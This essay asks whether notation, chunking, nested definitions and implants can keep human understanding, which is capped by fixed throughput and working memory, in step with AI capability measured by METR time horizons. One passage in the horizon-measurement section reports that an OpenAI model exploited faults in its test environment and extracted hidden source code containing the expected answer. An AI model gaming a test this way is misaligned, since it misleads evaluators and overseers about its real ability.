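# Can cognitive tools keep human understanding in step with machine reasoning?

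## What it would mean for human understanding to keep pace

A cognitive tool is anything outside the head that changes what a person can think through, such as a notation, a diagram, a program or an interface. Written arithmetic is the one most people learn first. Hardly anyone can multiply 4,738 by 2,916 in their head, because they would have to remember several partial products and carries while working out the next digit. With pencil and paper, almost anyone who went to school can get to 13,816,008 in a few minutes. The partial products are written down, so at any moment the person needs to keep in mind only two digits, a carry and the rule for the next step.

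AI systems now write long programs and proofs, and they can do more each month. People who want to understand this work have tools such as written arithmetic, and some far more powerful, but their brains stay the same. Better tools might let human understanding grow as quickly as machine reasoning, or each tool might give a single improvement that machines then overtake. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, gave the main reason for hope, which is that better tools also help people build better tools. The main reason for doubt is that the human mind has measured limits, which no notation has raised. Weighing these reasons requires a more exact definition of "keeping pace" and some idea of how fast machine reasoning is improving.

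### The basic terms

Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at one time. A pattern the person already knows, called a chunk, counts as one item however much it contains. The letters F, B and I are three items for someone who doesn't know the abbreviation, but one for someone who does. Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person can take in information and act on it. Pencil and paper relieve working memory, and good notation supplies chunks, but a person still has to take in the marks by eye at the same rate as before.

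Comprehension means grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and notice when it fails. Verification means establishing that a result is correct, with or without comprehension. A child who checks the product above on a calculator has verified it but may not know why the column method works. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis may be a much larger case. Zvi's *AI #196* reports secondhand that Anthropic used its model Claude to cut such a proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step.

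### Producing, following, checking and directing

A person might try to keep up with machine reasoning in four ways. They could produce the same results without the machine. They could follow what the machine has produced, which is usually easier, since reading a proof takes less work than finding one. They could check the results, and how hard that is depends on whether a mechanical test exists. Or they could direct the machine by choosing what it should attempt, judging whether the outcome was worth having, and stopping the work when it goes wrong.

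In ordinary life, people can often use or direct work that they could not produce or follow themselves. Few people mind that a calculator is better at sums, and many managers direct engineers whose code they could not follow. But such a manager relies on other people who can follow it. If nobody can, people have only checking to rely on when they direct the work, and they disagree about whether that is enough for oversight (people's ability to judge, correct and direct what AI systems do).

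People have so far lost more ground to AI in carrying out work than in directing it. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts from reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The human lead in directing work may not last, since the same account reports that METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier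 were clearly below it.

AI performance is just as uneven inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeed unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI still considers humans a core part of the research. The phrase "humans are falling behind" is too general to describe all of this.

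### Absolute reach and the relative gap

Human understanding can grow a great deal and still fall behind machine reasoning. Undergraduates today can solve mechanics problems that the best mathematicians of the early seventeenth century could not. Their memories are no better, but calculus and its notation make much of the reasoning routine. This is a gain in absolute reach, meaning what people can understand at all. It does not necessarily narrow the relative gap, which is the distance between human reach and machine reach.

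Machines use the same cognitive tools as people. Language models read and write in human notations, run programs and call proof checkers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks much of the advance of early 2026 probably came from additions such as code interpreters and verification, more than from larger models. He means this as a criticism of the models, but it also suggests that an invention meant to help people reason may help machines at least as much. If a new notation multiplies both human and machine reach by ten, people understand more than before, but the ratio of human to machine reach stays the same. To narrow the gap, a tool has to help people more than it helps machines. A display that exploits human eyesight might do so, but a more compact formal language probably would not.

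### How many months a tool buys

A constant-factor gain multiplies human capacity once, by a fixed number. A compounding gain makes further improvements easier, so capacity grows exponentially or faster. The difference matters because machine capability is growing exponentially, according to the available measurements.

Suppose machine capability starts at M₀ and doubles every D months, so that after t months it stands at M₀ × 2^(t/D). Human reach is flat. Then a new tool arrives and multiplies human reach by k, once. The ratio of machine to human falls at once to 1/k of what it was, and climbs back to its old value after T months, when 2^(T/D) = k. Taking logarithms gives

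T = D × log₂(k).

A tool that makes people ten times as capable (log₂ 10 is about 3.3) therefore gains them about 13 months if D is 4, and about 23 months if D is 7. Because the time gained grows only logarithmically, a hundredfold tool gains just twice as much time as a tenfold one. To gain a decade at once, a tool would have to multiply human reach by 2³⁰, or just over a billion, if D is 4, and by about 145,000 if D is 7. If the machines gain a factor m from the same tool, the time gained shrinks to D × log₂(k/m), which is a little over five months when k = 10, m = 4 and D = 4.

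A series of tools could hold the gap steady if they arrived fast enough. With D = 4, the formula requires a new tenfold tool every 13 months, which amounts to human reach doubling every four months. Such exponential growth needs some explanation of why new tools would keep appearing at that rate, which is what a compounding mechanism is supposed to provide. Even compounding growth could be too slow. If human reach doubled every two years, which no one has shown it to do, and machine capability doubled every four months, the gap would still double about every five months.

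### The measured doubling times

The best-known figures for D come from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a professional two hours.

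This gives k a fairly definite meaning, at least for producing. If a new tool let METR's professionals finish every task in a tenth of the time, and METR timed them again, every model's horizon would drop to a tenth of its former value. The formula gives the time newer models would take to bring the horizon back to its earlier level.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) refitted the trend using 228 tasks instead of 170. The formula gives the months in the table.

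| Period METR fitted | Doubling time | A twofold tool buys | A tenfold tool buys | A hundredfold tool buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6 months | 21 months | 43 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 3 months | 10 months | 19 months |

(The table says 21 months rather than 23 because it uses METR's figure of 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months.) Some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. With largely the same models, the old task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023 and 109 days for the period since 2024.

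Other estimates of the doubling time are near four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned that pace as a possibility for 2024. METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and use longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that the best models now complete tasks that would take a person about one working week. That doubling time is a thirdhand figure and deserves some caution, but it is close to the others. The disagreement is not very important here, because a tenfold tool gives people between ten months and two years over the whole range of estimates.

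D could also shrink. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year before on tasks that are easy to measure, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the same summary, METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If D halved, the time that any tool gains would halve too. Outsiders cannot test the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

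The longest horizons are hard to measure, because an estimate requires some tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was then using. That set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans take on only five of them and estimated the rest. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon then depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

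### Why the horizon is only a rough proxy

Even perfect measurements would show only how difficult a task a model can finish, while an overseer needs to know how much reasoning there is to understand. A bug that takes a professional two days to find may need only a five-line fix that a colleague can follow in ten minutes. Conversely, METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so solving them all doesn't lengthen a model's horizon, even though somebody now has a thousand solutions to read.

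The volume of machine reasoning may be growing faster than its difficulty. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. Dollar value is a crude measure of reasoning, and one month of growth doesn't establish a trend. But if use kept growing at that rate, it would double about every six weeks, which is shorter than any doubling time METR has fitted for AI time horizons.

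The tasks are also mostly software work, self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer scores the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: no dealings with other agents, few limits on resources, and little penalty for a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This seems too strong, since METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different absolute levels. It is harder to dismiss the narrower objection that automatic scoring is possible where answers can be checked without understanding the reasoning, so METR's horizon is most exact where people least need to understand it.

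The horizon is set at a 50% success rate, so the user still has to find out which tasks the model got right. Marcus objects that this threshold doesn't measure reliability. METR answers that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend, though at shorter durations, and the formula uses only the trend.

The trend itself may be slower in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal company figures to argue that AI reaches 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustment) and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold difference in level is only about five doublings, or 20 months at D = 4, so by itself it postpones the problem without changing the value of a tool. But Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly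 between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

OpenAI's own figures are consistent with a faster pace at lower success rates. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If the tasks are comparable, the length of task that agents complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which puts D below seven months. Both findings could be true if the length of task that agents sometimes complete is growing quickly, while the length they complete dependably is growing slowly. Then D is larger for dependable work, and a tool that helped people understand such work would give them more time than the 13 months that D = 4 allows.

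## The case that attention, throughput and working memory cap the gain

The formula T = D × log₂(k) treats a tool as a single multiplication of human reach by k. If every tool works like this, people need an endless supply of new tools to keep pace. The argument that every tool does work like this starts from the limits of the human brain:

1. A person takes in and handles information through channels of fixed capacity. Tools do not change how fast people take in information, how much they can hold in mind, or how many demanding things they can attend to at once.
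2. Anything a person comes to understand has to pass through those channels.
3. The amount there is to understand grows with machine reasoning.
4. So tools can only multiply a fixed capacity by a constant, and human understanding falls further and further behind.

Psychologists have been measuring these channels since the 1950s, and the claim that they are fixed has the most evidence behind it.

### Ten bits per second

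Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed most of a century of measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) and concluded that human throughput is about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, using the example of a typist, who could type any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one string out of 1,024.

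The formal measure is

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

Here H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, or how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If the person makes no mistakes, this second term is zero. Which differences between actions count depends on the task. In typing, for example, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

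An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about ten bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

Slow fingers could be the cause, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. These players spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands are not the main constraint. The table gives most of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected or calculated.

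| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 correct digits after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times with two to ten lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | One of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
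| Memorising a deck of cards | One of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Seven to nine letters in each glance | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings | Typically two objects, out of 1,000 nouns, in half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

Zheng and Meister miscalculate the information rate for the video game Tetris. They allow 36 placements for a piece and three to four pieces a second, and arrive at about 7 bits per second. But log₂(36) is 5.2 bits per piece, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second. They seem to have multiplied by the number of pieces before taking the logarithm instead of afterwards. The corrected figure is still only about twice their headline number, and they regard many of their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two.

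The senses take in far more than people can act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the roughly six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. People therefore act on about one bit in every 100 million that reaches them. This counts against any tool that works by showing people more. A good diagram can still help, because the visual system processes the whole image in parallel before the slow stage begins.

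### Whether the rate depends on what one counts

People who want to understand a machine's work mostly read, so the higher rates for language matter more here than the rate for typing. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, from the French national research agency CNRS. Multiplying this by the number of syllables per second gives nearly the same rate for every language.

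Zheng and Meister argue that this calculation overstates the rate because it leaves out much of the redundancy in language. When speech is measured in words instead of sounds, the estimate falls from 39 bits per second to about 13. The lower figure is Bergey and DeDeo's, as cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

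Counting bodily movement raises the figure much further. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten samples a second. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist with no apparent commercial interest, made a similar objection. He told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, however, he found the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight". Following a proof is a conscious task, so his objection gives little reason to expect that people could follow more proofs.

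The argument requires the rate to stay fixed, but its exact value matters less. If people take in 39 bits per second instead of 10, they are about four times as fast, but machine capability grows by that much in two doublings, or eight months when D is 4. *The restless brain* gives an upper range of about 100 bits per second for conscious awareness, and a fixed rate of 100 would still cap understanding.

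A more serious difficulty is that the number of bits in a message depends on what the receiver already knows. A character of English carries one bit only for someone who knows English. To anyone else the page is much closer to a random string, and copying it takes far longer. The way material is organised matters too. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports that when people responded to sequences of stimuli, each extra bit of surprise added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. But even when every step carried the same amount of information, reaction times varied with the pattern of links between the stimuli. Better organisation can therefore make the same number of bits easier to handle, which is one purpose of notation.

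### Whether an implant could widen the channel

Elon Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because they communicate with computers through their fingers, and that his company Neuralink aims to solve it by connecting computers directly to the brain. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass the limit.

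Existing implants are too slow to test this. The best handwriting decoder that Zheng and Meister cite produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A speech decoder reaches 62 words a minute, about half the speed of a good typist.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) expects wider brain interfaces to bring gains at first, because they bypass damaged nerves, reduce errors and predict the words a person is about to choose. Further gains depend increasingly on how quickly the person can form and confirm a thought. A decoder may pick up words that someone is reading silently or has decided not to say, so the person still has to approve the output, which takes time.

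Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister about the ultimate limit. All the measured rates come from people using ordinary bodies, and it is still unknown whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain. Jiang argues that nobody could upload a skill such as piano playing, because it depends on a particular pair of hands. But Jiang does not address whether an implant could write purely factual or conceptual knowledge, which is the kind that matters for following a machine's reasoning. The prediction that implants will not help is therefore plausible for communicating thoughts but largely untested for acquiring them.

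### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory limits how many things a person can relate to one another at once, however long they take. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two such limits. People asked to identify a single tone by its pitch could tell about six tones apart, or about 2.5 bits per judgment. People asked to repeat back a list could recall about seven items. The limit on tones is a number of bits, but the limit on lists is a number of chunks, so people can hold more by recoding the list to put more bits into each chunk. Someone who learns to read 101 as 5 and 110 as 6 can hold three times as many binary digits in the same number of chunks.

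The American psychologist Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to four chunks, give or take one, according to the summary in *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored in working memory*. This limit applies when people get as little help as possible from grouping and long-term memory. Researchers have taught people new chunks of several items each and found that the number of chunks they could hold stayed the same.

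Memory span varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives spans of about eight for digits, six for concrete words, four to five for colours and one or two for shaded cubes. "Fixed" should therefore mean that the span stays within a narrow range, and that practice makes chunks larger without increasing how many a person can hold.

Understanding a system often depends less on how many parts it has than on how many of them interact. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) therefore defined capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can handle. Halford and three colleagues then tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave bar charts of invented data to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such charts, and asked them to complete a partial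 description of each one. A chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, and it becomes three-way if icing changes how much flavour affects the preference.

To keep harder problems from simply having more to read, the researchers compared a pair of two-way problems with a single three-way problem that used the same number of bars, and did the same for the higher levels. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart", a comment Halford repeated in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

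The experiment measures the limit cleanly because it prevents people from getting around it. Halford emphasised in *Juggling Info* (2005) that the graphs stopped people from chunking the data, and the problems were also hard to split into parts. Good notation lets people do both. Halford concluded that humans could not understand a five-dimensional world, but mathematicians routinely prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces that they can't picture. They write a point as a single letter and deal with its coordinates one at a time, so they never have to hold all five dimensions in mind at once.

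### One demanding task at a time

Another American psychologist, Harold Pashler, studied what happens when two simple tasks overlap. A person might hear a tone and, a fraction of a second later, see a letter. They press a key to show whether the tone was high or low, and they name the letter. The closer together the tone and the letter come, the longer the person takes to name the letter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Pashler argues that people can see the letter while still dealing with the tone, but cannot choose a response to the letter until they have chosen one for the tone.

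Zheng and Meister treat the delay as evidence that the brain's central processing is strictly serial. They add that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although considering several at once would be a huge advantage. The same limit applies to someone supervising ten AI agents. The agents can work simultaneously, but the supervisor has to think about their reports one at a time.

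Nobody knows why attention, throughput and working memory are so limited. A shortage of neurons does not seem to explain it. According to Zheng and Meister, a computer model of simple decision-making needs only about 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. The case that these limits are fixed rests on decades of consistent measurements, without a known mechanism to explain them. Someone might find a way to change the limits, but nothing in the evidence suggests that a notation or a program will.

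### Experts who seem to escape the limit

Experts can seem to have much larger working memories than other people. A strong chess player can play without seeing the board, and a fluent reader can stop reading an article to answer the telephone and then resume with little loss. In 1995 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed an explanation they called long-term working memory. With years of practice, an expert learns to store new information in long-term memory quickly and in an organised form, so working memory needs to hold only a few cues for retrieving it. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* cites them, among others, for the finding that the amount people hold varies with their expertise.

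If they are right, the small span that Cowan measured applies to people with little relevant knowledge to draw on. This weakens the claim that working memory is fixed, but only within an expert's own field. In earlier work by Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised until he could repeat back about 80 digits, but his span for letters stayed at about six.

Expertise also seems to raise the limit on storage more than the limit on speed. Memory champions imagine a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and place the items along the route. The record holder in the table recalled 1,467 binary digits, far more than any estimate of working memory allows, but she took them in at only 4.9 bits per second.

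### What the limits imply for a career and a task

A person who takes in 10 bits per second for eight hours a day would take in 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, a day. Over 40 years of 250 working days each, that would come to 2.88 billion bits, or about 360 megabytes. At the reading rates in the table, the total would be between 1 and 1.6 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister make a similar calculation for a person who lives for 100 years and never sleeps, and get less than 4 gigabytes.

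The formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Zvi describes secondhand shows how slow 10 bits per second is. If a line of Lean has 40 characters and each carries one bit, as in English, reading the original 17.4 million lines at that rate would take almost ten working years. Reading the 76,000-line version would take about two working weeks. Shortening the proof saved more time than any plausible increase in reading speed could have, though reading every line would still not guarantee comprehension.

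The other calculation uses a formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains if part of a program has to run in sequence. Let h be the share of a task that a person must do, and let machines do the rest s times faster than before. The speed-up of the whole task is

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a task takes 100 hours and a person must do 5% of it, the human share h is 0.05. Machines ten times faster cut the total to 14.5 hours, a speed-up of about 7. Machines a hundred times faster give a speed-up of about 17. Even infinitely fast machines leave the five human hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, which is 20. A tool that halves the human part raises this limit to 40, where it stays however fast the machines become. As machine work gets cheaper, the human part also makes up a growing share of the cost.

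Amdahl's formula assumes that the task stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people use faster computers to solve larger problems, and that the sequential part of a program often doesn't grow with the problem. Similarly, the amount people have to understand need not grow as fast as machine reasoning. If an AI system searches for a year and finds a one-page proof, people have only one page to read. But if machines produce a thousand times as many results, and people want to understand all of them, the human part grows a thousandfold as well. More people could divide the work, though no single person would then understand the whole.

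### What a chunk can stand for

Even if the channels are fixed, everything has to pass through them, and the amount to be understood keeps growing, that does not prove that tools can bring only a constant gain. How fast someone's understanding grows depends on the number of bits they take in each second multiplied by how much understanding each bit brings. The measurements suggest that the number of bits is fixed. A constant cap on understanding would also require a limit on how much each bit can bring, and none of the measurements bears on that. Zheng and Meister's measure, for example, would give a typist about the same rate for copying out a shopping list as for copying out a physics lecture.

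A short message can convey a lot because the receiver already has most of the content. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes, and the listener supplies the wheels and the doors. Chunks can contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of paragraphs made of phrases, which are made of words, then letters, then strokes. A working memory with room for four chunks can hold four digits or four theorems. Mathematicians use this when they give a long expression a short name.

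People have to learn each chunk through the same slow channel, and to understand it they must be able to unpack its name when something goes wrong, not just repeat it. The 360 megabytes therefore do limit how many new chunks a person can learn in a career. But how much of that total a chunk uses depends mainly on how long its explanation is in terms the person already knows, which may be a few lines even if the fully expanded version would fill a library. The argument's weak premise is its unstated assumption that there is a limit to what a chunk can stand for. If there is no such limit, each new chunk could stand for more than any of the chunks it contains, and a mind with four slots and 10 bits per second could go on understanding more.

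## How nested definitions extend what a fixed memory can reach

Writing 999,999 as a tally takes 999,999 strokes, which would fill a thick book. If people have names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, they can instead write the name for a hundred thousand nine times, the name for ten thousand nine times, and so on down to nine strokes for the ones. That takes 54 names and strokes. Place notation, the ordinary way of writing numbers, replaces each group of nine with a single digit. That leaves six digits, which most people can hold in mind.

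Place notation is a simple example of how there is no limit to what a chunk can stand for. Defining a thousand as ten hundreds is no harder than defining a hundred as ten tens, yet each new name stands for ten times as much as the last. If the rest of mathematics works the same way, someone who learns names at a steady pace could extend their reach exponentially over time, with the same working memory and 10 bits per second.

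### How far a vocabulary reaches

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, argue that mathematics does work this way. They treat a piece of mathematics as an expression built from primitive symbols, and a definition or theorem as a name, or macro, for part of such an expression. To compare vocabularies, they use an expansion function f(s), the largest r such that s tokens are enough to write every expression of up to r primitive symbols.

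With tally strokes alone, f(54) is 54. With names for the powers of ten, f(54) is 1,999,998, because 1,999,999 is the smallest number that needs 55 tokens. Nine more tokens raise the reach to 19,999,998, and every further nine multiply it by about ten. Their Theorem 1 covers the general case, with n kinds of primitive symbol whose order does not matter, and names for b, b², b³ and so on copies of each kind. There f(s) stays within a constant factor of

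b^(s/(n(b−1))).

For ordinary numbers, n is 1 and b is 10, which gives 10^(s/9). The vocabulary grows far more slowly than the range of numbers it covers. A person can reach a million with six names and a million million with twelve.

The table compares several vocabularies for the numbers up to a million.

| Named numbers | Names to learn | Most tokens any number needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
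| Ten and a hundred | 2 | 10,017 |
| Powers of ten | 6 | 54 |
| Powers of two | 19 | 19 |
| Squares | 999 | 4 |

A fixed list of names, such as ten and a hundred, brings only a constant-factor gain. No token stands for more than a hundred strokes, so the notation can never shorten a number by more than a hundredfold. Naming the squares shortens numbers much further but requires too many names. Every whole number is the sum of at most four squares (999,999 is 999² + 43² + 10² + 7²), so four tokens are enough for any number. But a person would have to learn 999 names to get to a million and 999,999 names to get to a million million. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics is closer to naming the powers of ten, because people have limited room for new concepts and choose a few that greatly extend what they can express.

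### When names bring only a constant gain

The order of steps usually matters in a proof, unlike the order of strokes in a tally, so a vocabulary for proofs has to cover far more expressions. For example, 100 letters, each either A or B, can form 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰, but only 101 collections if order is ignored, one for each possible number of As.

Suppose someone has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, made up of the letters A and B and 1,022 macros. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, they can write about 2^(10s) different messages with s tokens. Expressing every string of r letters takes 2^r messages, so r can't be more than 10s. Whichever macros the person chose, the vocabulary reaches at most ten times as far as the bare alphabet. Doubling the vocabulary raises that limit only to eleven times.

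Theorem 4 extends this to vocabularies that keep growing. It allows up to cℓ^p macros that stand for strings of length ℓ, where c and p are fixed, so the number of macros grows polynomially with length. If s tokens spell a string of r letters, the average token has to stand for d = r/s letters. But the number of possible pieces of length d grows exponentially, and the number of named ones only polynomially. Once d is large enough, nearly all the pieces have no name. Aksenov and colleagues prove that f(s) is less than ds for any whole number d of at least 3 that satisfies

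n^d > 4e(n + c)d^(p+1),

where n is the number of letters and e is about 2.718. With two letters and up to ℓ² macros of each length ℓ, d = 18 satisfies the condition, so the vocabulary always reaches less than 18 times as far as the alphabet. This is exactly a constant-factor gain. They also construct a vocabulary that does better, but it contains exponentially many names at each length, which is far more than anyone could learn.

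Theorem 4 concerns the strings that are hardest to shorten. It shows that no modest vocabulary can shorten every string, but some strings, such as a million As in a row, are easy to name whether or not order matters. Mathematicians may not need a vocabulary that shortens everything if the results they care about are more like the million As than like a random string.

### The definitions in MathLib

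Aksenov and colleagues measured MathLib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. The version they used, from October 2025, contains about 464,000 definitions, lemmas, theorems and basic elements. An element's depth is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to primitive elements. Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in it as written, and its unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols after every name has been expanded.

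The median wrapped length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens from depth 0 to about 300, with no strong trend, while the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. One seven-token abbreviation in topology unwraps to 10⁴⁸ symbols. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, a companion paper (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), puts the longest proof as written at about 600 lines. At the reading rate assumed earlier for Lean, a person could read it in 40 minutes, but they would understand it only if they already knew the concepts it mentions.

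Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics behaves like place notation and unlike strings in which order matters. They think it is the small part of all possible mathematics where definitions help most.

The measurements support the claim about human mathematics better than they support the contrast with ordered strings. If X₁ stands for AB, X₂ for X₁X₁, and X₃ for X₂X₂, then order matters, since AB is not BA, but every definition is two tokens long and the unwrapped length doubles at each level, much as in MathLib. Aksenov and colleagues predict otherwise because they assume that macros are so sparse among ordered strings that one would hardly ever contain another. But mathematicians build new concepts out of old ones on purpose. The pattern in MathLib therefore reflects how people construct definitions, and it would look much the same whatever the rest of mathematics was like.

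MathLib's contributors also choose to formalise results that interest them, and they split long proofs into lemmas, which by itself would keep the wrapped length roughly constant. A true statement whose only proof is a billion lines long, with no useful lemmas, would probably never be included. Automation also shortens the wrapped lengths. A command such as "simp" tells Lean to look for simplifications by itself, and counts as one token however many steps Lean fills in. The library shows that people can build 300 levels of concepts without the individual pieces getting longer, but it doesn't show how many results can't be broken down this way.

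Aksenov and colleagues argue that most of formal mathematics does resist compression by definitions. They consider statements that some long, patternless logical formula is false whatever truth values its variables take. Researchers believe that proving such a statement typically takes exponentially many steps, because the formula has no structure for a definition to capture. Aksenov and colleagues add that radically shorter proofs would contradict the conjecture P ≠ NP, but this seems to be the wrong conjecture. Short proofs for all such statements would contradict a stronger one, NP ≠ coNP, and neither conjecture settles how long the proofs are for a typical formula. Their conclusion is still plausible, but it depends on assumptions they don't state.

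### Counting the same part many times

The figure of 10¹⁰⁴ includes repeated material, so it doesn't measure how much distinct mathematics one theorem contains. To get the unwrapped length of an element, Aksenov and colleagues multiply the unwrapped length of each element it refers to by the number of times it refers to it, then add up the results. If a proof uses a lemma three times, they count the lemma's whole expansion three times.

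This makes enormous numbers easy to produce. Suppose the first of 346 definitions stands for two primitive symbols, and each later one stands for two copies of the one before. The last expands to 2³⁴⁶ symbols, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁴, which is more than the longest element in MathLib. A person could read all the definitions in a few minutes but would learn nothing new after the second, because the rest repeat the same step.

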